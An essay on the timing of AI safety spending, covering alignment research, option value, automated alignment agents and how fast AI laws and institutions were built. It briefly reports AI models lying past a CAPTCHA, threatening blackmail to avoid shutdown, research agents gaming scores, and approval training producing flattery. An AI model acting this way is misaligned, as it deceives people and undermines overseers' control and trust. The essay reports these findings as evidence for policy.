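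Christiano's comparison also doesn't specify when "later" begins. By 2023 he already thought a year of work was worth much more than it had been in the field's early days. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 should regard 2026 as late and spend more of their resources then.

### Has the warning already come?

Hanson and Dai agreed that people should start work when the warning signs appear, but disagreed about whether they already had. Dai thought the right starting date depended on how hard the problems are, which sign leaves enough time to solve them, how much tools will improve on their own, and how well money keeps its value. He argued that someone could reject foom and still conclude that it was already time for serious work.

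Hanson replied that AGI wasn't remotely close. He didn't believe people who saw signs that it was, partly because researchers in almost every field call for more funding. Dai answered that Christiano could earn more in other work and that Dai himself took no salary for his own. But Dai admitted that he knew of no really good argument that AGI would arrive within the next few decades.

Part of Hanson's case in that exchange looks weaker now. He called it "crazy extreme" to put a 15% chance on human labour being obsolete within 10 years and 35% within 20, and offered to bet against it. Those figures would not be unusual among forecasters today. In 2022 he also observed that no AI system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. Researchers have since seen models lie to get past a CAPTCHA and threaten blackmail to avoid being switched off. These are concrete faults in real systems, the sort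 of evidence Hanson said would make work on control worthwhile, though they fall well short of a coup.

He might answer that small faults call for ordinary repairs and that a larger effort can wait for larger faults. One of Dai's readers asked how large a fault would have to be, and whether people should wait until they could see a superhuman AI trying to take over the world. The reader worried that AI might push people aside gradually, over years, and that even those years would not be enough time to solve alignment from scratch.

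Dai favored starting early because he thought the safest approaches to alignment might depend on hard philosophical problems that could take a century to solve, so even a clear ten-year warning would come far too late. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected the useful work to begin once people could see the actual systems. Dai's argument is less persuasive to anyone who thinks engineering and testing will be enough.

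A saver also has to believe the warning when it comes. Hanson worries that decades of premature alarm about robots will lead the public to ignore a justified one, much as people now dismiss enthusiasts who always say it is time to colonise space. He gives this as a reason to keep quiet for now, but it is also a problem for his own plan, which needs officials to release a large reserve quickly on the advice of a few experts. He suggests a tracking system so that people know when it is time. The ministry would then have to agree in advance which test results will release the fund, before anyone has an interest in disputing them.

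### Saving is different from spending on present harms

Hanson's argument supports keeping a reserve for preventing catastrophe, and the stronger the argument is, the more the ministry gives up by spending that reserve on present harms. If the ministry moves £10 million to fraud prevention today, it loses the £36 million of research that the fund could have bought in 2038. The fraud work therefore has to do more good to justify the money than it would if the only alternative were £10 million of safety research now.

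The case for saving therefore supports spending on present harms only if a pound does more good against those harms today than it would against catastrophe later, after growing through investment. Dickens's model can't settle whether that is true, because its donors fund only safety research until AGI arrives.

Dai's point about the crowded pool could provide part of the premise. If extra money will achieve little in 2038 and there is little worth funding in 2026, the money should go elsewhere. Dai mentioned another altruistic cause as a possibility, but did not specifically mention AI's present harms.

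The ministry might also be unable to save. Many government departments lose whatever they haven't spent by the end of the year, and no department can save staff time or a minister's attention for later. If officials have nothing useful to do about catastrophe until 2038, they may as well work on fraud in the meantime. Hanson's argument therefore supports shifting staff to present harms more strongly than shifting money, although those officials could also use the years to learn how advanced AI works.

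In 2019, Hanson thought it was a fine time to tackle deepfakes and computer security, since those problems already existed. But he most wanted to redirect people who think about the distant future toward studying other distant futures. He suggested a book with one chapter on AI risk and nineteen on different scenarios.

Short timelines can also lead people to put present needs first. ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who has pledged to give to charity, reasoned in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* that the time to give to global health is now. If superintelligence comes soon and goes horribly, the biologist won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help that badly. By that reasoning, moving the median forecast from 2032 to 2045 makes it less urgent to spend on people who are suffering today.

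## The case for starting alignment research early

Money can be saved until the danger is clearer, but some research can't wait that long, because it takes years to finish or because later work depends on it. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, tried to work out which kinds of work should be done early and which late.

### What to do early and what to leave

Ord's main reason for delay is *nearsightedness*. A distant danger is hard to make out, so early work on it may be misdirected. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learns that AI wasn't the biggest risk, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to do the work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and Christiano gave the same ratio nine years afterwards.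 Nearsightedness counts most against detailed work on one design of AI system, since the design may be obsolete before anything dangerous exists.

Four other effects favour an early start. One is *course setting*, which means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and correcting it. Ord gives the example of a movement that trains specialists against one danger when it should train people who could work on several. Each year the mistake continues, more people have the wrong training. Research on how dangers compare, or on whether a whole approach to alignment could ever work, is therefore most valuable early on.

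*Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability that take little effort to maintain. Someone who plans to get a degree should do so early in their career, when they have more years left to use it. For the same reason, a research field benefits more from training, shared software and well-run organisations if it develops them early.

*Growth* is work now that brings in more work later. Ord estimated that invested money can buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, while an early hour spent persuading people to join might produce a hundred hours of work later. The growth levels off once the easily persuaded have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may drift from its aims or collapse. The potential for growth is a reason to favour teaching, and research interesting enough to attract other researchers.

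The last effect, *serial depth*, applies to work whose steps must be done in order, just as builders must finish the ninth storey of a skyscraper before the tenth. It favours starting early on deep theoretical problems, where each result depends on the one before.

Ord concluded that people worried about extinction should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most direct research for later decades. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. The decade he set aside for groundwork ended in 2024, and the ministry's median of 2045 is only 19 years away, so his advice to put off direct research is partly out of date.

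One of Ord's readers doubted that a field could grow on groundwork alone. The reader wrote that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about research attracts people who like to talk, and that trying things teaches lessons that planning would not. Ord had already allowed for some of this. He accepted that early direct research might show whether a risk is credible, or win enough academic respect to bring in mainstream scientists, but he counted those as benefits to course setting and growth. A ministry that agreed with him would judge a 2026 experiment by the people it trained and the doubts it settled, and wouldn't mind much if the result went out of date.

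In January 2026 an editor at the Effective Altruism Forum reposted Ord's essay and asked whether the movement had spent the intervening decade well. One reader answered that it should have put more into growth and less into research, because it still lacked the talent needed for big problems. A handful of forum comments can't show whether that reader is right, but putting too little into growth is the mistake Ord was warning against.

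### Work that more people can't speed up

Serial depth is the effect Ord was least sure about, and it matters a great deal to anyone who plans to wait. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that solving alignment takes eight years of steps that must follow one another, plus 100 person-years of work that people can share out. With n researchers the job takes

*years needed = 8 + 100/n*

Suppose a research problem requires eight years of work that must be done in sequence, plus 100 researcher-years of work that can be divided among people. Ten researchers would need 18 years, a hundred would need nine, and a thousand would still need slightly more than eight. If a ministry gets five years' warning, no budget will be enough. Hanson sets this possibility aside when he treats problem-solving as a matter of total resources. If the sequential part takes only one year, a hundred researchers finish in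 two and Hanson's plan works well.

Ord's examples from business suggested that the serial part takes a couple of years at most. The history of *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check directly, suggests it takes longer. In 2018 researchers published several proposals, including debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Eight years later, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) found it unclear whether these proposals work for the kind of judgement that alignment research needs. One unsolved problem is how to combine many uncertain findings that share the same weaknesses.

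"A couple of years" looks optimistic for this sort of problem, though eight calendar years don't prove that the work required eight years of sequential steps. The teams were small, and more money might have sped them up.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists have a way to put a price on acting before the facts are in. Let *s* stand for something a planner will learn later, such as whether advanced AI is dangerous, and let *U(a, s)* be the net benefit of taking action *a* when *s* is true. The *option value* is what the planner gains by being able to choose after learning *s*, compared with having to choose before:

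*option value = E[max U(a, s)] − max E[U(a, s)]*

Here *E* means the average over everything the planner might learn, and *max* means picking the best action. Option value is never negative, because the planner can ignore anything they learn.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this idea in 1974 to the development of wild land. A planner who dams a valley can't get the valley back, so if better information is coming, the planner should be slower to build than the average forecast suggests. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory spends money it can't recover and gives up the chance to wait for more information. It should build only if the expected profit covers the value of that lost chance.

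Both examples favour delay because the action is irreversible, and a supporter of Hanson might reasonably cite them. With alignment research, *failing* to act may be the irreversible step, since a ministry that has trained nobody by the time of the warning can't go back and train them. In that case option value favours a small early start. In *Import AI 473*, Clark reports similar advice from the think tank RAND, which wants the United States to spend money now to preserve its options on an uncertain path to superintelligence.

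Suppose the ministry will learn in 2038 whether advanced AI is dangerous, and now puts the chance that it is at 10%. If the danger is real, a large programme costing £200 million would prevent £1 billion of damage. Only people who already know the field could run that programme, and there would be no time to train others once the ministry learns of the danger. Keeping a small group at work from 2026 costs £10 million, which would have grown to £18 million by 2038 if invested instead.

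With the group in place, the ministry has a 10% chance of a net gain of £800 million, which is worth £80 million on average. If it had to decide on the large programme before the warning, it would reject it, because an expected benefit of £100 million doesn't justify spending £200 million. So the whole £80 million is option value. After subtracting the £18 million, the small group is worth £62 million. Waiting is worth nothing, because the ministry can't respond if the danger turns out to be real.

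Changing one assumption at a time shows what this depends on.

| What the ministry assumes | Start small in 2026 | Wait for the warning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £62m | £0 | Start |
| A programme built from scratch in 2038 works half as well | £62m | £30m | Start |
| A programme built from scratch in 2038 works 90% as well | £62m | £70m | Wait |
| The chance of danger is 2% | −£2m | £0 | Wait |
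| The early group has a one-in-five chance of learning the right things | −£2m | £0 | Wait |

Waiting is the better choice if latecomers can do at least 82% as well as people with a head start, if the danger is less than about 2% likely, or if the early group has less than about a 23% chance of learning something that turns out to matter. The last condition quantifies Ord's point about nearsightedness. If that chance is one in ten, his pessimistic figure, the early group loses the ministry £10 million. The loss is the same if the warning never comes, unless the small group can achieve something by itself.

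£1 billion is far too low an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost. A higher figure makes all three conditions for waiting much harder to meet, including the first, because a head start that improves the late programme by even 1% would be worth many times what it costs. This argument is a little too easy, since a large enough disaster would justify almost any project with some chance of helping. The ministry still has to compare different ways of spending £10 million on alignment, and for that it needs some idea of which early projects are likely to stay relevant.

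### Starting when the time needed equals the time left

Many people who put off preparing for AGI seem to estimate how long preparation takes and how far away AGI is, and plan to begin when the two are equal. In an online exchange in 2025, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes called this a terrible model, arguing that nobody knows either number and nobody will until it is too late. He thinks people should be doing the plentiful useful work that is already available, and should have been doing more of it in 1995.

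Byrnes argues that it is hard to know how much time is left. He cites Wilbur Wright, who guessed that powered flight was 50 years away and flew two years later. Outsiders will hardly do better than an inventor judging his own project. Byrnes also doubts that people will notice when to start alignment research. Researchers have pursued many obscure approaches to AI for years or decades without impressing anyone. He guesses that once such an approach is impressive enough to make sceptics feel urgency, zero to two years might be left. After Yann LeCun set out his own route to human-level AI in 2022, Byrnes replied with an essay on its unsolved alignment problem. He describes himself as arguably the only person on Earth working on that problem.

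Byrnes was responding to a post arguing that AGI by 2032 was extremely unlikely. Its author replied that when to start preparing was a separate question, which the post did not address. The case for starting 35 or even 100 years ahead could be right even if AGI is far off, the author wrote, depending on factors such as how suddenly AI improves, how hard alignment is and what sort of system AGI turns out to be.

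The author is right that the two questions are logically separate, but this weakens the case for waiting more than it weakens Byrnes's argument. Brookings went straight from "AGI is remote" to "there is plenty of time", and that inference fails if the questions are separate.

But the author also raised a difficulty that Byrnes didn't really answer. AGI might combine today's methods with hand-written logic and take off suddenly. Or engineers might copy a mouse brain around 2065 and a human brain around 2125, and the copies might improve gradually for decades. The author thought it would be hard to find anything worth doing now that would help in both cases, especially for someone who also had to show that the work wouldn't backfire.

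When neither date is known, any starting date carries some risk of being late, but that alone does not show that people should start at once. People can use the option calculation to judge when reducing that risk is worth the resources. Byrnes's argument also depends on useful work being possible today, and past research offers some evidence about whether it is.

### What early research has achieved

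The best-known success of early alignment research is learning from human preferences. In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to what they wanted. A program learned to predict those choices, and the researchers used its predictions to train the robot. The robot learned to do a backflip that would have been hard to specify in code, using about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

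By 2019 OpenAI researchers were applying reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models, and in 2020 they used it to improve summaries. Early in 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was also trained this way, that November. By 2023 Meta was training its Llama 2-Chat assistant on more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

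"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) described a method that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person choose the better of two video clips, over and over. Five years later, the same basic method helped train ChatGPT, a mass-market product. It worked for chatbots, which the researchers didn't have to foresee, because it needed only a system that could produce two outputs and a person who could prefer one. This partly answers the objection that early researchers can't know what future AI will look like, since some early alignment research does carry over to systems its inventors never imagined.

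How much it did for safety is less clear. Computer scientists had been training agents on human feedback since the 2000s, and companies that wanted a pleasant chatbot had strong commercial reasons to develop the technique themselves, so it may have been developed anyway. The technique also made AI products far more attractive, which probably sped up the race to build them. And people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences can teach a model to flatter. Bowkis and colleagues note the deeper limit that approval doesn't show an answer is correct on questions where human judgement is systematically flawed.

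The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in Berkeley, is the usual example against starting early. It began much earlier, in the 2000s, and spent years studying the mathematics of idealised agents, such as how a perfectly rational machine should reason about its own future decisions or about theorems it hasn't yet proved. Some of this work was admired as mathematics, but very little of it affected how companies built or trained language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and don't resemble those idealised agents. In 2020 the institute told supporters that a newer, mostly unpublished line of research had largely failed, and it later turned its main effort to policy and public persuasion.

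Early alignment research did give the field part of its vocabulary. Researchers still use "corrigible", for example, for a system that lets people correct it. By Ord's standards, that is a modest contribution to course setting, and so is learning that a line of research is unproductive, if others take note.

Two cases picked with hindsight can't give a success rate, but they suggest that it may matter whether researchers can test their ideas on a working system, as the 2017 team could and the institute mostly could not. Researchers funded by a ministry in 2026 would have far better systems to experiment on than anyone had in either period, so their chance of learning something relevant should be better than Ord's one in ten.

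### Will automated researchers make early work redundant?

All of this history is about human researchers. If AI systems can soon do alignment research quickly and cheaply, a ministry might leave the work to them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested automated alignment research on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They gave each fault to a team of five AI agents. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to two days. The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements also appeared on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

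For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher earned $150.

The researchers each submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so owed something to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to treat the contest as a direct comparison. Still, the agents are useful largely because they can make 150 attempts over a weekend, and human researchers seem unlikely to keep up with them at this kind of task.

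Agents in the same experiment made heavy use of earlier human work, even though those that started from a researcher's idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. Every team had first surveyed the published literature, most of which people wrote. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods built on a technique published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a descendant of the 2017 work. When the experimenters removed the literature survey from one run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score, down from 29%. The size of that drop is uncertain because it comes from a single run.

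The agents also had a score to improve, because people had chosen the ten faults and built or selected the tests for them. Without a test, an agent can't measure its progress. Chen and colleagues list faults that are unknown, or too rare for anyone to have built a test, among the main reasons their approach could fail. Monitors also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

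Choosing what to work on is harder to score. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had given confident opinions. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the team estimated that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so most may have done no better than guessing.

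That comparison somewhat favoured the people. The researchers had discussed their disagreements with a partner before settling on their scores, which the models could not do, and before those discussions they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score could also be off by about ten points either way. The gap is probably real, but part of it may come from the researchers' discussions.

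Other tests from late 2026 give conflicting results about what AI lacks. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses in which AI's taste in experiments exceeded a human expert baseline. In their own political science test, the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. That would leave people to choose research directions.

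*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests nearly the opposite. It collected more than 90,000 AI research proposals based on the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what human researchers published in 2026. The models identified the researchers' topics reasonably well but rarely their concrete approaches. A model might have had a better idea than the researchers did, so matching their work is an odd measure of quality, but expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to those that no human paper resembled.

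Plans for 2045 shouldn't assume that models will still be bad at any of this. The difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues describe could last longer, because it comes from the limits of the people checking the work. They argue that automated research could lead everyone to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs doing it aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the rest, but in alignment research the experiment might be the release of a misaligned superintelligence.

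In their example, ten papers each give some evidence that a new model is safe. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance of danger at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, together they lower the chance of danger to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than a single paper, which would leave the chance of danger at one in three. A reviewer who treated them as independent would then underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper were correct as far as it goes.

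### Which early work keeps its value

If automated research keeps improving, the early work most worth funding is work that lets people direct and check it. This includes developing tests for faults nobody can yet measure, finding better ways to judge research that is too complex for one reviewer, and training people until they have enough experience to tell a good proposal from a bad one. That training takes years, so experienced people are the least likely of the three to be available at short notice.

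*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 forum essay, goes further, arguing that even theory with no hope of practical use for decades is worth starting, because AI systems that later take over the research could build on a half-finished human programme. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to research. The essay's main example is the theory of idealised agents, the field in which the Berkeley institute had so little practical success.

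Some of its readers were unconvinced. One thought short timelines still made such research about ten times less useful, and worried that a flawed theory would pass its errors on to the machines. Another pointed out that AI companies will control most of the computing power, so a research programme their leaders don't respect may never get to use it. A third said the AI doing the work might not be trustworthy, which is the problem the research was supposed to solve.

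These are good reasons not to fund theory merely because it is unfinished. They are weaker for a ministry whose median forecast is 2045, because it has time to learn which theories are worth handing over, and human researchers might finish some of them. The ministry can most safely postpone research that is mainly engineering, such as running hundreds of variations on a known training method, which agents already do for about $4 an hour.

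## The case for building institutions early

Laws and public bodies also take time to create. That time is easier to measure than the time it takes to finish a piece of theory, because governments publish the dates of what they do.

A law, a treaty or a new government agency usually goes through five stages before it protects anyone. People in power recognise the problem, officials or legislators write a draft, and everyone whose consent is needed agrees to it. The rules then come into force, often after a grace period, and the government hires people who can read an AI company's safety report and tell whether to believe it.

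If all this takes two years, a ministry with a median forecast of 2045 could leave most of it until around 2040. If it takes fifteen, the ministry can wait only about four years, or less if AI arrives before 2045.

### Which stages money can shorten

Money helps most with the last stage of building an institution, which is hiring staff. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the UK's new AI taskforce in June 2023. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the responsible department then had one AI researcher. Less than a year later, the institute that grew out of the taskforce had more than 30 technical researchers. Hiring was difficult even with an initial £100 million from the government. Computer Weekly reported that Hogarth's team publicly described persuading leading researchers to join as its hardest challenge, because the government could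 not match what companies paid.

Drafting a law costs little, and having an existing law to work from speeds it up more than a bigger budget would. Illinois legislators based much of their 2026 AI law on laws from California and New York.

Agreement depends on calendars, elections and bargaining, and opponents' money can slow it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the governor, Kathy Hochul, had until the end of the year to act and could negotiate changes as a condition of signing. She took until 19 December. During those months the technology industry lobbied against the bill, and Hochul at first proposed replacing nearly all of it with a version of California's law, according to the encyclopedia article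 *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

Legislators usually delay a law's entry into force on purpose. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that some duties start later, which gives developers time to build compliance programmes. Companies could shorten that work by hiring more lawyers, but technical standards are harder to speed up because committees of experts have to agree on them. In May 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. The European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act*, records that the bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, and published the first standard in October 2026.

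Events tend to do more for recognition than the research and demonstrations a ministry can pay for. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a minister called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". The government announced its taskforce about five months after that release, although researchers had been warning about advanced AI for well over a decade.

### How long real institutions took

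Each duration in the table runs from the first formal proposal, where there was one, until the institution could do a substantial part of its job.

| Institution | Start | Agreement | In operation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Political deal, December 2023 | Last high-risk rules apply, August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | Predecessor SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | Governor signs SB 53, September 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
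| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | Governor signs, December 2025 | In force, January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Earlier version introduced, February 2026 | Governor signs, July 2026 | Audits begin, January 2028 | 1 year 11 months |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | Institute launched, November 2023 | Over 30 technical researchers, May 2024 | 1 year 1 month |
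| White House accord | Companies sign, September 2026 | Deadlines set, early December 2026 | Deadline for hiring auditors, end of December 2026 | 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Scientists' warning, June 1974 | Treaty agreed, September 1987 | In force, January 1989 | 14 years 6 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | President Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 | Statute approved, October 1956 | Agency founded, July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
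| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which IAEA inspectors check | Same proposal, December 1953 | Treaty opened for signature, July 1968 | In force, March 1970 | 16 years 3 months |

The starting points are not quite comparable. The ozone figure includes eleven years of scientific argument and preliminary diplomacy, while the figures for AI laws leave out the years when few politicians took the subject seriously. The nuclear figures also make the process look faster than it was, since they leave out 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused.

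The EU's total includes a postponement. Its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2027. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the missing standards first. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the old deadlines. Evidently the EU can agree within eight months when the deadline is known in advance.

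California lost time reaching agreement. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire independent auditors every year from January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law without the audits. The final version of New York's law broadly follows SB 53's framework, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). The first American audit requirement will now begin in Illinois in January 2028, two years later than SB 1047's would have.

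How much use would each institution be if work on it started now and transformative AI arrived in 5, 10 or 20 years?

| Built at the pace of | AI in 5 years | AI in 10 years | AI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 3.9 years of use | 8.9 years of use | 18.9 years of use |
| New York's law | 3.2 years of use | 8.2 years of use | 18.2 years of use |
| Founding of the IAEA | 1.4 years of use | 6.4 years of use | 16.4 years of use |
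| EU AI Act | 2.3 years late | 2.7 years of use | 12.7 years of use |
| Montreal Protocol | 9.5 years late | 4.5 years late | 5.5 years of use |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 11.2 years late | 6.2 years late | 3.8 years of use |

A single country can pass a modest law in time on any of these timelines. Binding treaties, at the pace of the older cases, help only if AI is about 15 years away or more. A longer timeline therefore allows for some institutions that could not be finished in time on a short one, provided somebody starts on them.

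If the ministry starts a law at the EU's pace in January 2027, all of it will apply by April 2034. On its advisers' forecast, there is a little over a one-in-four chance that the AI they are forecasting will arrive before then. If the ministry starts in 2038, the law will be complete in 2045, and that chance rises to nearly one in two. A three-year warning would give a late starter enough time for a law like New York's, with about a year to spare, but less than half the time the EU has needed.

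### How the fast ones managed it

The UK taskforce had unusual political backing. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, it would have the same delegated authority as the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, and its chair would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The taskforce also hired people already trained elsewhere. *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* lists recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, with more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI, about ten times what the department had eleven weeks earlier. Less than eight weeks after the report, Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years.

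A government can't build up 150 years of experience in a few months. Companies, universities and charities had funded that experience over the preceding decade, and the UK government hired the people who had it when the need became obvious. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. A country that tries in 2038 to do what the UK did in thirteen months will need a similar supply of people, and someone will have to maintain that supply until then.

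The taskforce and its successor also needed no new law, because the institute isn't a regulator and relies on companies to let it test their models. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was faster still, for much the same reason. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments by six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies can agree to voluntary terms like these quickly, but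 they can drop them almost as easily.

Illinois suggests that institutions built quickly need not be weak. BillTrack50's *AI Safety Measures Act* shows a first version of the state's law in February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* records that in May a senator put the text into SB 315, a bill that until then would only have made technical changes to a law on predatory loans. The governor signed it eight weeks later. The law is binding, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

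Even so, Illinois wrote its law much faster than it can build the capacity to carry it out. Audits start 18 months after signing, and the state's emergency management agency doesn't have to publish its first report on safety incidents until January 2029. The trade group CCIA objected that no credible system of independent AI auditors exists yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). If that is right, it supports announcing audit requirements earlier, since firms have little reason to train auditors before someone has to hire them.

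New York had the same trouble. Legislators first wrote the RAISE Act to take effect 90 days after signature (Baker McKenzie), which would have been March 2026. In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the office that oversees the law (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general's enforcement unit followed in November. On the original schedule, the law might have been in force for six months before anyone worked full time at the office, though a nearer deadline might have led officials to hire faster.

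### The case against early rules

An early law can aim at the wrong thing. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, so that software for screening job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. It barely covered general-purpose models, which can write an essay, screen an applicant or help plan a cyberattack, depending on what the user asks. The Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on them during negotiations. If the EU had passed the 2021 draft within a year, its AI law would have contained almost nothing about the technology behind ChatGPT.

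The slow passage of the EU's AI Act helped, but so did its early start, because legislators could add a chapter on general-purpose models to a bill that was already open. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. If the EU had instead made a new proposal just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it had moved at the same pace, the rules would have begun to apply in early 2027. Starting early with a flawed draft probably saved about a year and a half.

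Other faults in a law may be harder to remove. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act still overregulates and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only provided more time. If she is right, the EU took two years after the Act entered into force to postpone rules that it needed to rethink.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can easily change its course but doesn't know which changes it will need. By the time the harm is plain, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions an early British royal commission on the motor car that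 thought dust from untarred roads was the most serious problem.

Opponents of early regulation usually quote the first half of the dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control. A ministry whose median forecast for advanced AI is 2045 is a little like that royal commission, and the further off the technology is, the more likely detailed rules are to address the wrong problem, as the commission did with dust. But the second half of the dilemma, that a technology is harder to control once people depend on it, matters just as much. Companies and public services will depend on AI far more in 2038 than in 2026, and so will the politicians who would have to vote for restrictions.

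There is also a good deal of evidence that governments can move very fast when frightened. In March 2020, the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week, and the country approved a vaccine within the year. Spending 19 years preparing for something may therefore seem unnecessary if an emergency session could settle it in days.

Britain's emergency measures against Covid-19 came quickly partly because they built on earlier work. Officials had already drafted a bill for a flu pandemic after an exercise in 2016, and researchers at Oxford made their vaccine with a method they had spent years developing for other diseases. The ozone treaties followed a similar course. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and sharing information but did not limit any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.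 Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months after that report, much faster than they had moved before, and by then they had a treaty to attach the limits to and diplomats who knew the subject.

A quick response is also possible only if the crisis leaves time for one. A chatbot scandal or a large cyberattack would leave plenty of time, but a permanent loss of control might not. Ord expects that by the time the uncertainty about AI is resolved, it will be too late for anything except "knee-jerk responses".

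### Which measures keep their value

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct once they know more. The Vienna Convention fits that advice well. Its research and meetings would have been useful whichever chemicals turned out to be damaging the ozone layer, whereas a detailed limit on the wrong chemical would have achieved nothing.

Current AI measures differ in the same way. Some gather information or train people, while others write into law a technical detail that made sense at the time.

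| Measure | Value if transformative AI arrives in 2045 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff who can test models | Mostly kept | They can study each new generation of systems as it comes out |
| Duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours (Illinois, New York) | Mostly kept | Any kind of AI can cause an incident, though legislators will have to update the definitions |
| Protection for whistleblowers (California, Illinois) | Mostly kept | It hardly depends on the technology |
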